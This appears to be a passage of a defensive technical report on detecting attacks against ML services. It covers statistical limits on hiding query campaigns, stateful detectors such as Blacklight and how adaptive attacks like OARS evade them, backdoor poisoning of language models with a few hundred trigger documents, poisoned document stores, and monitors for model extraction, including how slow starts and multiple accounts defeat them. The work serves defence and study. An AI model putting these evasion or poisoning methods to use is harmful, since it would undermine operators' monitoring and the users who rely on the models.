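To see how much this attacker can take, let p be the share of ordinary queries that are useful to the attacker, such as maths questions, and c the larger share that the attacker wants. The least detectable mixture keeps ordinary proportions among the useful queries and among the rest, and changes only the balance between the two. Each query then adds on average:

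d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

Khilar measured p = 1.48% in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and studied campaigns of about 1,640 queries a week. At that rate, ordinary users would ask about 24 maths questions in 1,640 queries. An attacker who raises the share to 2% would ask about 33. This adds 1.4 a week to the evidence, so an ideal monitor would need a little over three weeks on average to detect the campaign.

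When c is close to p, the evidence grows with the square of the excess. An attacker who wants to keep the total below ln(1/α) over n queries can therefore add only about:

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

Over twelve weeks, n is 12 × 1,640 = 19,680. With α at 1%, the formula allows an attacker about 51 maths questions on top of the 291 expected from ordinary users. The number of maths questions in a sample that size varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17, so the attacker can hide an excess of about three standard deviations. Both the standard deviation and the excess an attacker can hide grow with the square root of n, so continuing for 48 weeks, four times as long, would only double the excess to about 103 questions.

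The square-root law predates language models. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012), Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved that over n uses of a noisy radio channel, a sender can hide a message whose length grows only with √n. If the length grows faster than that, either the observer detects the transmission or the receiver can't read it reliably. A similar law limits messages hidden in images.

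The figure of 51 assumes the monitor has a list of the attacker's accounts and watches only those. With such a list, an ideal monitor would catch a campaign in which half the queries were maths questions after about four queries, but Khilar's working detectors, which had to find the accounts themselves, almost never caught one.

Without the list, an attacker can make each account imitate a type of user, such as someone who asks mostly about maths. If the monitor can see every account's type, the limit is on how many accounts the attacker can hide. If a share q of A accounts belong to ordinary maths users, the attacker can hide about √(2Aq ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q))) more accounts among them over w weeks. With 100,000 accounts and q at 0.25%, the attacker can hide only about 14 accounts among 250 genuine ones over twelve weeks, because such users are rare.

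### Dependent weeks and shifting traffic

The formula for the wait adds up weekly evidence as if the weeks were independent, but customers have habits that carry over from one week to the next. A company that spends a month testing a model on maths problems looks suspicious four weeks running for a single reason, and a monitor that counts each week as fresh evidence may well raise a false alarm. Dependence can also help attackers avoid detection. Jung and colleagues point out that if a port scanner alternated exactly between failed and successful connections, its score would go up and down forever without reaching either threshold.

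*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, reports that a 1998 result extends his limit on detection delay to dependent observations under certain conditions. To use this result, the operator needs a good model of how one week's traffic affects the next.

Changes in ordinary traffic are a more serious problem. Suppose the normal share of maths questions could be anywhere between 1.48% and 1.8%, depending on the school calendar. Over 19,680 queries, that uncertainty amounts to 63 questions, more than the 51 the square-root law allows. In the formula for the wait, D becomes the distance from the campaign to the most similar traffic that could still be innocent. If an innocent change could look exactly like the campaign, D is zero and the wait has no limit.

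*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) excludes this kind of lasting uncertainty about the background from its version of the law. It cites earlier work in which uncertainty about noise lets a sender hide a message whose length grows in proportion to n. The square-root law may therefore understate how much data a patient attacker can steal from an operator.

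Traffic does shift in practice, and in Khilar's data, thresholds set on early weeks later produced about 12 times the intended number of false alarms. The usual remedy is to keep recalculating the threshold from recent weeks, but an attacker can exploit this by starting small and growing slowly, so that the campaign becomes part of the baseline. A longer history doesn't necessarily help, because a 1% threshold sits at the 99th percentile of past scores, and high-scoring attack weeks start to set it once they exceed 1% of the history. Khilar found that a slow start sharply reduced every detector's success, and recommends keeping a frozen copy of old traffic for comparison.

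### What metadata adds

The limits for matched queries apply only to a monitor that uses nothing but the queries. Providers also have metadata such as IP addresses, payment details and the times of requests. An attacker who copies the students' questions perfectly must also copy the way students connect and pay. The divergence for queries and metadata together equals the divergence for queries plus whatever the metadata adds once the queries are known. The second part is never negative, so an ideal monitor cannot do worse with metadata, although a real one can if, for instance, it treats everyone behind one office's IP address as a single attacker.

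The square-root law still holds when the observer has metadata. Ahmadi and colleagues gave their observer timing, metadata and all other side information that could physically be available, and the length of the hidden message still grew with √n. That length was also proportional to the noise left after the observer had subtracted everything predictable. If accounts behave like radio signals in this respect, which nobody has shown, better metadata would reduce how much an attacker could do undetected, but not to zero.

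The larger benefit may be finding the accounts. If two accounts share a payment card, the provider can start with them and search for others whose queries follow the same pattern. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, this kind of search found nearly all the rest, although Khilar also supplied the campaign's size.

Determined attackers can use separate cards, devices and addresses, so Khilar assumes that the provider has failed to link their accounts. The hardest case is a relay, a reseller that passes on real customers' requests through many accounts. If those requests have the same joint distribution as ordinary traffic, their content gives the provider no evidence. The provider can then detect the relay only from metadata or from some habit of the reseller, such as mixing several customers' conversations in one account.

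## Experiments on detecting adversarial inputs and poisoned data

Laboratory experiments provide the detection rates that published rules lack. Most experiments on adversarial inputs use image classifiers, and most of the detectors look for one indicator, a series of similar queries.

### Why attackers send long runs of similar queries

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photo of a dog "cat" after a change too small for a person to notice. If the classifier returned a confidence score, almost every query would help the attacker, because a drop from 93% to 92% for "dog" would mean the latest change had helped. But many services return only the label, and nearly every small change to a clear photo of a dog leaves the label unchanged.

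An attacker who sees only labels has to work near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. Small random changes to an input there sometimes flip the label. The attacker counts these flips to estimate which way to move, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats the process. The estimate is accurate only if the samples lie close together, so almost every query is a near-copy of an earlier one.

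These runs can be very long. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) ran two well-known attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photos in ten classes. The label-only version of the NES attack, which normally uses 200 queries for each estimate of the direction in which to change the image, needed about 325,000 queries on average to produce one adversarial image. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary without estimating a direction, needed about 14,700.

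### Stateful detection, step by step

Stateful detection means judging a query by comparing it with earlier queries. The detector that Chen and colleagues built works as follows:

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each incoming image into a list of 256 numbers. The detector stores the list under the sender's account.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored images from that account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances from it.
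3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
4. The operator closes the account, and the detector clears that account's stored queries.

The threshold is the distance at which 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. A detector that compared pixels directly would be easy to fool, because shifting a photo slightly to one side changes many pixel values even though a person would see the same picture. The researchers therefore trained the encoder to give an image and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies similar lists of numbers, and to give unrelated images different ones.

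*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains how alarms are counted with a small example that uses three neighbours instead of 50. Out of ten queries, the first three only fill the memory, and the fourth can raise an alarm. The detector then starts again with an empty memory, so ten queries can raise at most two alarms. With 50 neighbours, the limit is one alarm for every 51 queries. NES set off 6,377 alarms per adversarial image and the Boundary Attack 288, both almost exactly one per 51 queries, so the detector was raising alarms about as often as it could.

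Both attacks still succeeded every time, because an attacker can open a new account after each alarm. The detector only makes the attack harder. Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query. Their best disguise, produced by a neural network, worked for 76% of images and cut the alarms to 97 per success. When they compared queries by pixel distance instead of using the encoder, the same attack set off only 12 alarms per success.

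The detector's protection then depends on the price of an account. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran newer, more efficient attacks against this detector and needed between two and 21 accounts per image, which an attacker could create with a handful of email addresses.

### Blacklight and fingerprints across accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, to catch attackers who spread their queries across several. Comparing whole images would be too slow, so the detector, also called Blacklight, compares short fingerprints of them.

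Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window along the pixels and converts each stretch into a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if anything in the stretch changes. It adds a secret random value to every hash calculation so an attacker can't compute the hashes in advance. A CIFAR-10 photo produces 3,053 hashes, of which Blacklight keeps the 50 with the highest values. Changing a few pixels affects only the windows that contain them, so two near-copies usually share most of their 50 hashes. If a query shares more than 25 with any earlier query from any account, Blacklight rejects it.

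The researchers tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. It detected four of the five attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. The false-positive rate was under 0.1%, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks succeeded against the 2019 detector 78% to 100% of the time when the attacker could switch accounts. That detector clears its memory after every alarm, so it flagged under 2% of the attack's queries.

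Blacklight also has to empty its memory periodically, perhaps once a day. An attacker could stop after each rejection and resume the next day, but even the fastest attack would then take about three years.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

Feng and colleagues noticed that each rejection gives the attacker information. An attacker who tracks which queries the detector accepts can estimate how different queries have to be from one another, and space later ones accordingly. The researchers called this method OARS and added it to six existing attacks. The table gives the success rate of the best of the six against each detector, with and without OARS. PIHA fingerprints images differently from Blacklight, and IIoT-SDA protects a classifier that recognises malware on industrial devices.

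| Detector | Data | Best ordinary attack | Best attack with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% |
| Blacklight | CelebaHQ (faces) | 0% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 100% |
| PIHA | CelebaHQ (faces) | 39% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Industrial malware | 91% | 100% |

The extra effort was small. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, NES with access to confidence scores needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which would add less than a dollar at typical API prices. The most expensive case added about $18.

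When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight more sensitive, all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Running Blacklight and PIHA together also failed. The operator could return random labels instead of rejections so that the attacker learns less, but a random label may be the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

One small test used text, which makes it closer to the example company's message filter. Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms in film reviews from 100% to 0%. An adaptive version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which might spoil the meaning of a real message.

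Li, Shan and colleagues had tested Blacklight against several adaptive attacks of their own, and it held up well. In January 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* described another attack that evades Blacklight, by adding randomness to its queries. A detector's score against the attacks its designers thought of is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against the next one. In the same paper's tests, Blacklight still caught the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time, so it remains useful against people who run standard attack software without changing it.

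### Judging a whole run at once

OARS works by keeping each query just far enough from its nearest neighbour. The queries as a group are still much more alike than ordinary traffic, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to build a detector that is harder to evade. The detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so related queries form clusters. An attack produces one large, dense cluster, while most ordinary queries stay unconnected or form small, loose ones. The detector scores how closely the queries in each cluster are connected, and a neural network then analyses the shape of suspicious clusters.

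With this detector in place, OARS attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. But the detector is slower than Blacklight. It ignores clusters of 15 queries or fewer, and in tests with ordinary attacks it needed about 20 queries to detect one, compared with about five for Blacklight. Some attacks on CIFAR-10 images finish within ten queries, so two of the six attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time on that dataset. The neural network learned from examples of attack runs, so it might do worse against an attack whose clusters have a different shape.

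### Why a fixed camera sets off alarms

A camera above a car park may send a classifier nearly the same picture every few seconds. A detector that looks only for similar queries will mistake this for an attack. Early experiments measured low false-positive rates on collections of unrelated photos, where this problem doesn't show up. When Li, Zhang and colleagues sent frames from YouTube videos of faces, the detectors Blacklight and PIHA wrongly flagged 31.68% and 23.66% of them, while their own detector wrongly flagged 0.23%.

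*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's confidence scores to distinguish a camera's queries from an attacker's. The operator can see these scores even if customers receive only labels. In a series of car park pictures, the score for "car" goes up and down as people walk past, but one picture's score is a poor predictor of the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the image approaches the decision boundary.

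Their detector has two phases. The first groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but with looser settings that catch more attacks and also flag more cameras. Once a group has 15 queries, the second phase applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm if scores without such dependence would produce a pattern this strong less than 2.5% of the time.

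To test it, the researchers hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of which were camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks. "Tuned" means the researchers searched for the settings that made Blacklight most accurate on this task.

| Detector | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
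|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Lee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, but that is the ImageNet average, and the rate reached 0.09 in the Boundary Attack test. Blacklight's rate of 0.42 comes from a deliberately difficult mixture in which almost three in ten harmless images were camera stills. Either detector would raise far fewer false alarms on a service that receives mostly unrelated photos. On traffic like the test mixture, a rate of 0.06 would still mean 60,000 false alarms per million harmless queries, far too many for a person to read.

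The results were better when the detector judged complete runs of 50 images. On each collection, it caught all 100 attack runs and raised no alarm on 100 runs of successive camera stills. Blacklight with default settings flagged at least 96 of the camera runs. But 50 stills may be too few to include slow changes. At dusk, the scores could drift for hours as the light fades, and the Ljung–Box test is designed to detect that kind of dependence.

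The evidence that this detector resists OARS is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues tested the similarity phase against OARS versions of two attacks, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their versions also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded with the same two attacks 82% and 98% of the time, usually in a few thousand queries. Lee and colleagues may therefore have used weaker versions of the attacks. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the Ljung–Box test and tries to hide the drift, for example by sending queries out of order.

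### Inputs that arrive in a single query

None of these detectors can catch an adversarial image prepared on a substitute model, because there is no run of queries to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, and they measured how often such images work. Of the images they prepared on a substitute, 59% to 74% fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier when any wrong label counted as success, and 19% did when a specific wrong label was required. Their substitute was trained on the same photos as the target, an advantage a real attacker might not have.

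As a remedy, they suggest changing how the classifier is trained instead of monitoring it. A classifier trained on adversarial images from several other models is harder to fool. The attack success rate fell to between 14% and 16% when any wrong label counted as a success, and to 1% when the attacker had to produce a chosen label, but errors on ordinary photos nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

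Attackers can also develop most of an attack on a substitute model and finish it on the target. Zheng and colleagues studied this in adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker adds a pattern to images so that someone else's classifier does a different job, such as sorting medical pictures. Preparing the pattern on a substitute reduced the number of queries and made the 2019 detector less effective, though it still caught enough to hinder the attacker.

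A detector that judges single queries has to find something odd in the input or in the model's answer. Low confidence is an obvious sign to check, since an image near the decision boundary gets almost equal scores for two labels. Lee and colleagues discuss an earlier detector that counts these near-ties for each account. They note that it may react too late, because an attacker who has reached the boundary is close to success and can finish from another account or on a substitute model. The target model may also classify the finished image with high confidence. For some of their tests, Chen and colleagues built images that fooled the substitute with high confidence, to make them more likely to fool the target too.

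Detection of single adversarial inputs has generally worked poorly. By 2019, researchers had proposed many tests for whether an image looked unlike normal data, but effective detection had proved so difficult that Chen and colleagues examined sequences of queries instead. Some of those researchers also accepted a false-positive rate of about 5%, 50 times the rate Chen and colleagues allowed.

Operators can still use low confidence to decide which inputs a person should read. In the phishing detector case from NIST's taxonomy, about one in 46 of the uncertain samples was adversarial, so finding the attacks by hand is tedious but possible. That figure does not measure how many attacks the detector misclassified with high confidence.

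### Poisoned training data

The useful evidence of poisoning is in the training data, because a poisoned model may not misbehave for a long time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

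At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

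An operator would be unlikely to find the poisoned documents by spot checks. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Ordinary testing of the finished model could also miss the backdoor, because testers don't know the trigger. In a related experiment, models learned to switch from English to German at the trigger but did not switch for similar phrases. The drift monitoring that MITRE recommends would probably show nothing until someone used the trigger.

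Souly and colleagues did not test whether automatic filters would catch the poisoned documents. A filter for nonsense text might well have caught them, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. The poison in the language-switching experiment, or in the one that taught a model to answer harmful requests, would be harder to filter because it could be fluent text.

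The experiment on harmful requests is the closest to the situation of the example company, which trains an existing model further on staff conversations. In that experiment too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But a smaller data set is easier to inspect. If 250 of 20,000 conversations were poisoned, a reviewer who read 200 at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned conversation, but would still have to recognise it.

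Records of where each example came from make the search much easier. If 400 employees contribute those 20,000 conversations, the average is 50 each, and an account that suddenly supplies 250 stands out. An operator can also compare counts by class. When the company retrains its message filter, a jump in messages labelled harmless, mostly from a few accounts, would be worth investigating. A backdoor with a fixed trigger requires that trigger in every poisoned example, so a rare phrase that recurs in otherwise unrelated conversations is a sign of poisoning even if no single account looks unusual.

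All of these signs are easier to evade than they sound. An attacker with 25 accounts needs only ten poisoned conversations from each. There may also be no sudden jump. Souly and colleagues found that how they spread the poison through the training data had little effect on whether it worked, which suggests that an attacker could contribute slowly over months. As with drift, these signs can have innocent causes, such as a product launch.

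If the operator does find poisoned examples, the same records help to find the rest, because they list everything else that came from the same accounts or web pages. Relying on later training to remove the backdoor is risky. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

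### Poisoned document stores

Counting contributions is little help with a shared folder, where one poisoned document can be enough. The signs are more likely to be in the folder's change history and the retrieval log, if the company keeps one. For instance, an unfamiliar author might edit a payment document, or a file added yesterday might start to appear in the answers to dozens of unrelated questions. A document that hides instructions for the model could show up in the same records.

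These indicators are inferred from how retrieval works and, unlike the methods for image classifiers, have no measured detection rates. They are also weak on their own, because a legitimate document, such as a new holiday policy, would be just as popular on its first day. For a few high-risk facts, the company can check the content directly. If a document gives a supplier's bank account number that differs from the accounts department's records, someone should review it before the chatbot repeats it.

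## Experiments on detecting model copying through the API

Copying a model takes many queries, but unlike the queries in an attack on an image classifier, they need not resemble each other. A copy learns more from varied queries, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates would probably miss most copying campaigns. Researchers instead test whether a whole set of queries differs from what ordinary users send. They first tested single accounts and later all of a service's traffic.

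### The spacing of one account's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first general detectors of model extraction. The detector, also called PRADA, checks whether the distances between an account's queries look natural.

Most of the attacks studied start with a small set of real images. The attacker trains a rough copy of the model on its answers to these images, then makes synthetic images by moving each existing image a fixed step in a direction that the copy is sensitive to. Distances between unrelated images vary, and a chart of them looks roughly like a bell curve. Because of the fixed step, the synthetic images all lie about the same distance from their originals, which adds a detectable spike to the chart.

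For each new image, PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. Once an account has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose score is close to 1 if the remaining distances fit a bell curve and lower if they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold chosen from honest traffic.

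On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two of these attacks after 120 to 140 queries. The first 100 were real images, so it needed only 20 to 40 synthetic ones. A third attack began with 5,000 random images, and PRADA caught it after 5,560 queries. PRADA raised no false alarms on this classifier. On traffic signs, it missed one attack until the researchers raised the threshold, because the attack used such large steps that the distances between its queries looked natural. At the higher threshold, PRADA often raised false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached, much as a fixed camera sets off Blacklight.

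An attacker can also hide the spike by adding useless queries at other distances. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself, and several simple ways of producing them failed. Sending only natural images turned out to be easier. KnockoffNets, a later attack, does this with pictures from another collection, such as photos of clothes sent to a digit classifier. These pictures are not generated with a fixed step, and *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to this kind of copying.

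### Why many accounts defeat a per-account test

Two of the three attacks on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries each, and the third used 10,000. An attacker who divided 1,600 queries among 50 accounts would send 32 from each, so PRADA would never have the 100 distances it needs to start testing. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that enough accounts would defeat their method.

Lowering the minimum wouldn't help much. There are about 1.28 million pairs among 1,600 queries, but if the attacker divides the queries randomly among 50 accounts, only 2% of those pairs are in the same account. PRADA could therefore rarely compare a synthetic image with its original. When Khilar ran per-account tests on campaigns spread over 50 accounts, the tests caught at most 1% of the campaigns. Khilar also cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that real distillers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

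### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

If an attacker spreads queries across accounts, the provider can pool the accounts and test their combined traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests text queries in windows of 1,500, which can come from one account or from all of them.

As in the 2019 image detector, an encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, and queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a batch of 1,500 past queries from ordinary users. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is the average similarity within the past batch, plus the average similarity within the new window, minus twice the average similarity between the two:

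MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the past batch, y and y′ are different queries from the window, and k measures similarity, from close to 0 for unrelated queries to close to 1 for queries that mean nearly the same thing. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If the average similarity is instead 0.30 within past traffic, 0.50 within a window full of medical questions, and 0.25 between the two, the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

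The detector repeats the comparison with 20 different past batches and averages the scores. To set the threshold, it compares 1,000 pairs of past batches with each other and takes the score that 95% of the pairs stay below, so the provider needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension questions or text derived from Wikipedia, while the ordinary queries included film reviews, news and medical chats. The table compares the MMD test with a version of PRADA that the researchers adapted to handle text and use the same windows.

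| Attackers' share of the window | MMD test raises alarm | Adapted PRADA raises alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Without the adaptation, PRADA did even worse on text, raising alarms on 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

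The sharp drop at 5% follows from the formula. When attackers send a share ρ of the queries in a window, the expected score is ρ² times the score for a window containing only attack queries. In the medical example, a share of 10% gives 0.003 instead of 0.30, and 5% gives less than 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from the random variation between ordinary windows. Scores vary less between larger windows. In a test on five of the combinations, the detection rate at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

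The measured false-positive rate is lower than the 5% expected from the threshold alone, probably because each incoming window gets the average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. Even 0.3% could be a lot for a large provider. A service with 15 million queries a day would fill 10,000 windows, about 30 of which would raise false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also tried attackers who choose queries close to normal traffic. In one film-review task, this cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. At shares of 10% or more, the test still flagged every window.

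### A monitor tested on real chat traffic

Khilar used real conversations instead of fixed collections of text, developing the design on about one million WildChat messages sent over 56 weeks. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks, none of which had been used to make any choices. Khilar counted each internet address as one account, which is only approximate because an office or a household may share an address.

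Khilar inserted 50 colluding accounts into each week's traffic, and together they sent about 1,640 queries. Each sent about as many queries as a typical account, so volume did not distinguish them. In a plain campaign, all the queries were computer-generated maths problems, while in a padded campaign half were real users' messages on other subjects.

The monitor summarises each account's topics and subtracts what the previous four weeks of traffic would predict. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way, and scores how concentrated the group's topics are. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of scores from past traffic.

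Khilar's first version gave more weight to accounts that differed more from normal, so one person who only ever asked about chemistry could outweigh 50 colluders who each asked some maths. Padding made this worse by shrinking each colluder's difference from normal. When the colluders gave their most distinctive queries to five sacrificial accounts, the monitor flagged those five and none of the other 45. A later version, called hollowed selection, compares only the direction of each account's difference and ignores its size. An account that spends half its queries on maths still leans towards maths, so padding hides it less well. The sacrificial accounts also no longer protected the rest.

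On the 17 untouched weeks, Khilar's three main detectors caught 86% to 100% of the plain campaigns, with about 2% false alarms. Only hollowed selection caught padded campaigns. It caught 50% to 57% of them among 64 to 252 accounts, and 96% when Khilar included all of a week's reasonably active accounts (260 to 469). These rates are rough because they come from only 17 weeks of data.

### Small shares, slow starts and harmless benchmarks

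Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the development tests, because WildChat has few active accounts in any week. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05%. When Khilar tested shares of 2.5% or less, no detector both kept false alarms low and caught a useful fraction of campaigns.

The difficulty was finding the right accounts. In one test, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000. As the colluders' share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the first version of the monitor went from catching every campaign to catching none. But when Khilar scored the true group of colluders directly, it passed the threshold at every population size, so the monitor missed campaigns because its search picked other accounts.

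When the campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors caught almost nothing. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness by putting attack queries into the past traffic that their test treats as normal. When 5% of the past traffic came from attackers, the test caught only 0.3% of windows with the same 5% share, because those windows looked like the past traffic. It also raised alarms on 62.7% of clean windows, because they no longer matched the contaminated past traffic.

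Khilar's monitor also can't distinguish copying from other uses that concentrate on one subject. Customers often test a model by running a standard set of questions through it. When Khilar simulated customers running GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts, the monitor flagged them in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as a real campaign. Broader benchmarks caused alarms in only 2% to 7% of weeks. Khilar had designed the score to detect a property of computer-generated training data, but campaigns made of questions written by people triggered it even more often. An alarm therefore justifies investigating the accounts, but it is a poor reason to ban them.

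### How much evading campaigns learned

An attacker who avoids detection still needs a useful copy. To measure usefulness, Khilar trained a small language model, the student, on each campaign's questions and answers. Before training, the student could solve only 3.5% of GSM8K problems. The table shows its gain from 3,000 queries, with the results for hollowed selection.

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Detection by hollowed selection |
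|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary messages | 7.6 | 50% to 96% |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like users | 4.4 | Evaded |
| Real users' messages, chosen to include more maths | 2.2 | 4% or less |

Campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the gain from the plain campaign. The attacker struggled to find enough questions that were both useful and natural. Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 maths problems in the style of WildChat users, but a classifier classed only 7.9% of them as written by real users. The best evading campaign used the equivalent of 151 distinct questions.

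The 42% figure comes from one small student model on one test of 400 problems, where a gain of 4.4 points means about 18 more correct answers. A stronger model might write more convincing questions. The drawback of hiding also disappears if the student already has most of the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and no more from 900. An attacker could send 100 questions from 50 accounts, two from each, and these monitors would probably not detect them.

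Quick detection doesn't prevent all the damage either. The monitor caught plain campaigns in their first week, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries.

### Why the false-alarm rates disagree

Khilar also ran the MMD test on WildChat, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate was 11.6%, while Liu and colleagues had measured 0.3% for the same kind of test. A provider that tests once a week would get about six false alarms a year at 11.6%, and about one every six years at 0.3%.

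The two experiments define ordinary traffic differently. Liu and colleagues split a fixed collection of ordinary queries, using 80% as the past and drawing their test windows from the other 20%. This split made past and present traffic alike. Khilar kept the weeks in their real order, so each week's traffic differed from the last as users came and went and their interests changed.

Drawing queries at random from a collection also separates queries that came from the same user. In a real week, one person might send 200 questions about the same chemistry course, but a random sample from a large collection would contain only a few of them. Real weeks therefore vary more than random samples, so a threshold based on random samples is too low. Khilar found that thresholds based on shuffled accounts failed for this reason, and recommends comparing only with whole past weeks.

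Liu and colleagues warn that traffic may drift, and suggest recalculating the threshold regularly. Khilar's version already did this, using the eight preceding weeks, and still produced 11.6% false alarms. Eight weeks may be too few to show how much normal traffic varies from week to week.

The MMD test can tell campaigns from ordinary traffic fairly well. When Khilar chose the threshold with hindsight, so that false alarms came to exactly 1%, the test caught 58% of plain campaigns. But a provider has to choose the threshold in advance. A provider whose model does one narrow job, such as rating film reviews, might get close to the 0.3% false alarm rate that Liu and colleagues measured. A provider of a general chatbot should expect something closer to the rate Khilar found with a threshold chosen in advance, although that figure comes from only 24 weeks.

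### Starting from accounts already known

The monitor did much better when it was given 30% of the colluding accounts at the start, which a shared payment card might reveal. Adding the 50 accounts whose topics were skewed most like those of the known accounts recovered 96% to 100% of all the colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where colluders made up 0.5% to 2%. The search without any known accounts had mostly failed at these population sizes. The result is somewhat optimistic because Khilar chose the thresholds with hindsight and gave the monitor the campaign's size.

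The timing of requests can also reveal more of a campaign's accounts once some are known. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) builds on the fact that a campaign program usually sends a question, waits for the full answer, and then sends the next question from another account. If eight such programs share 40 accounts, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and whenever one goes quiet another soon becomes active, a pattern that 40 independent users would not produce.

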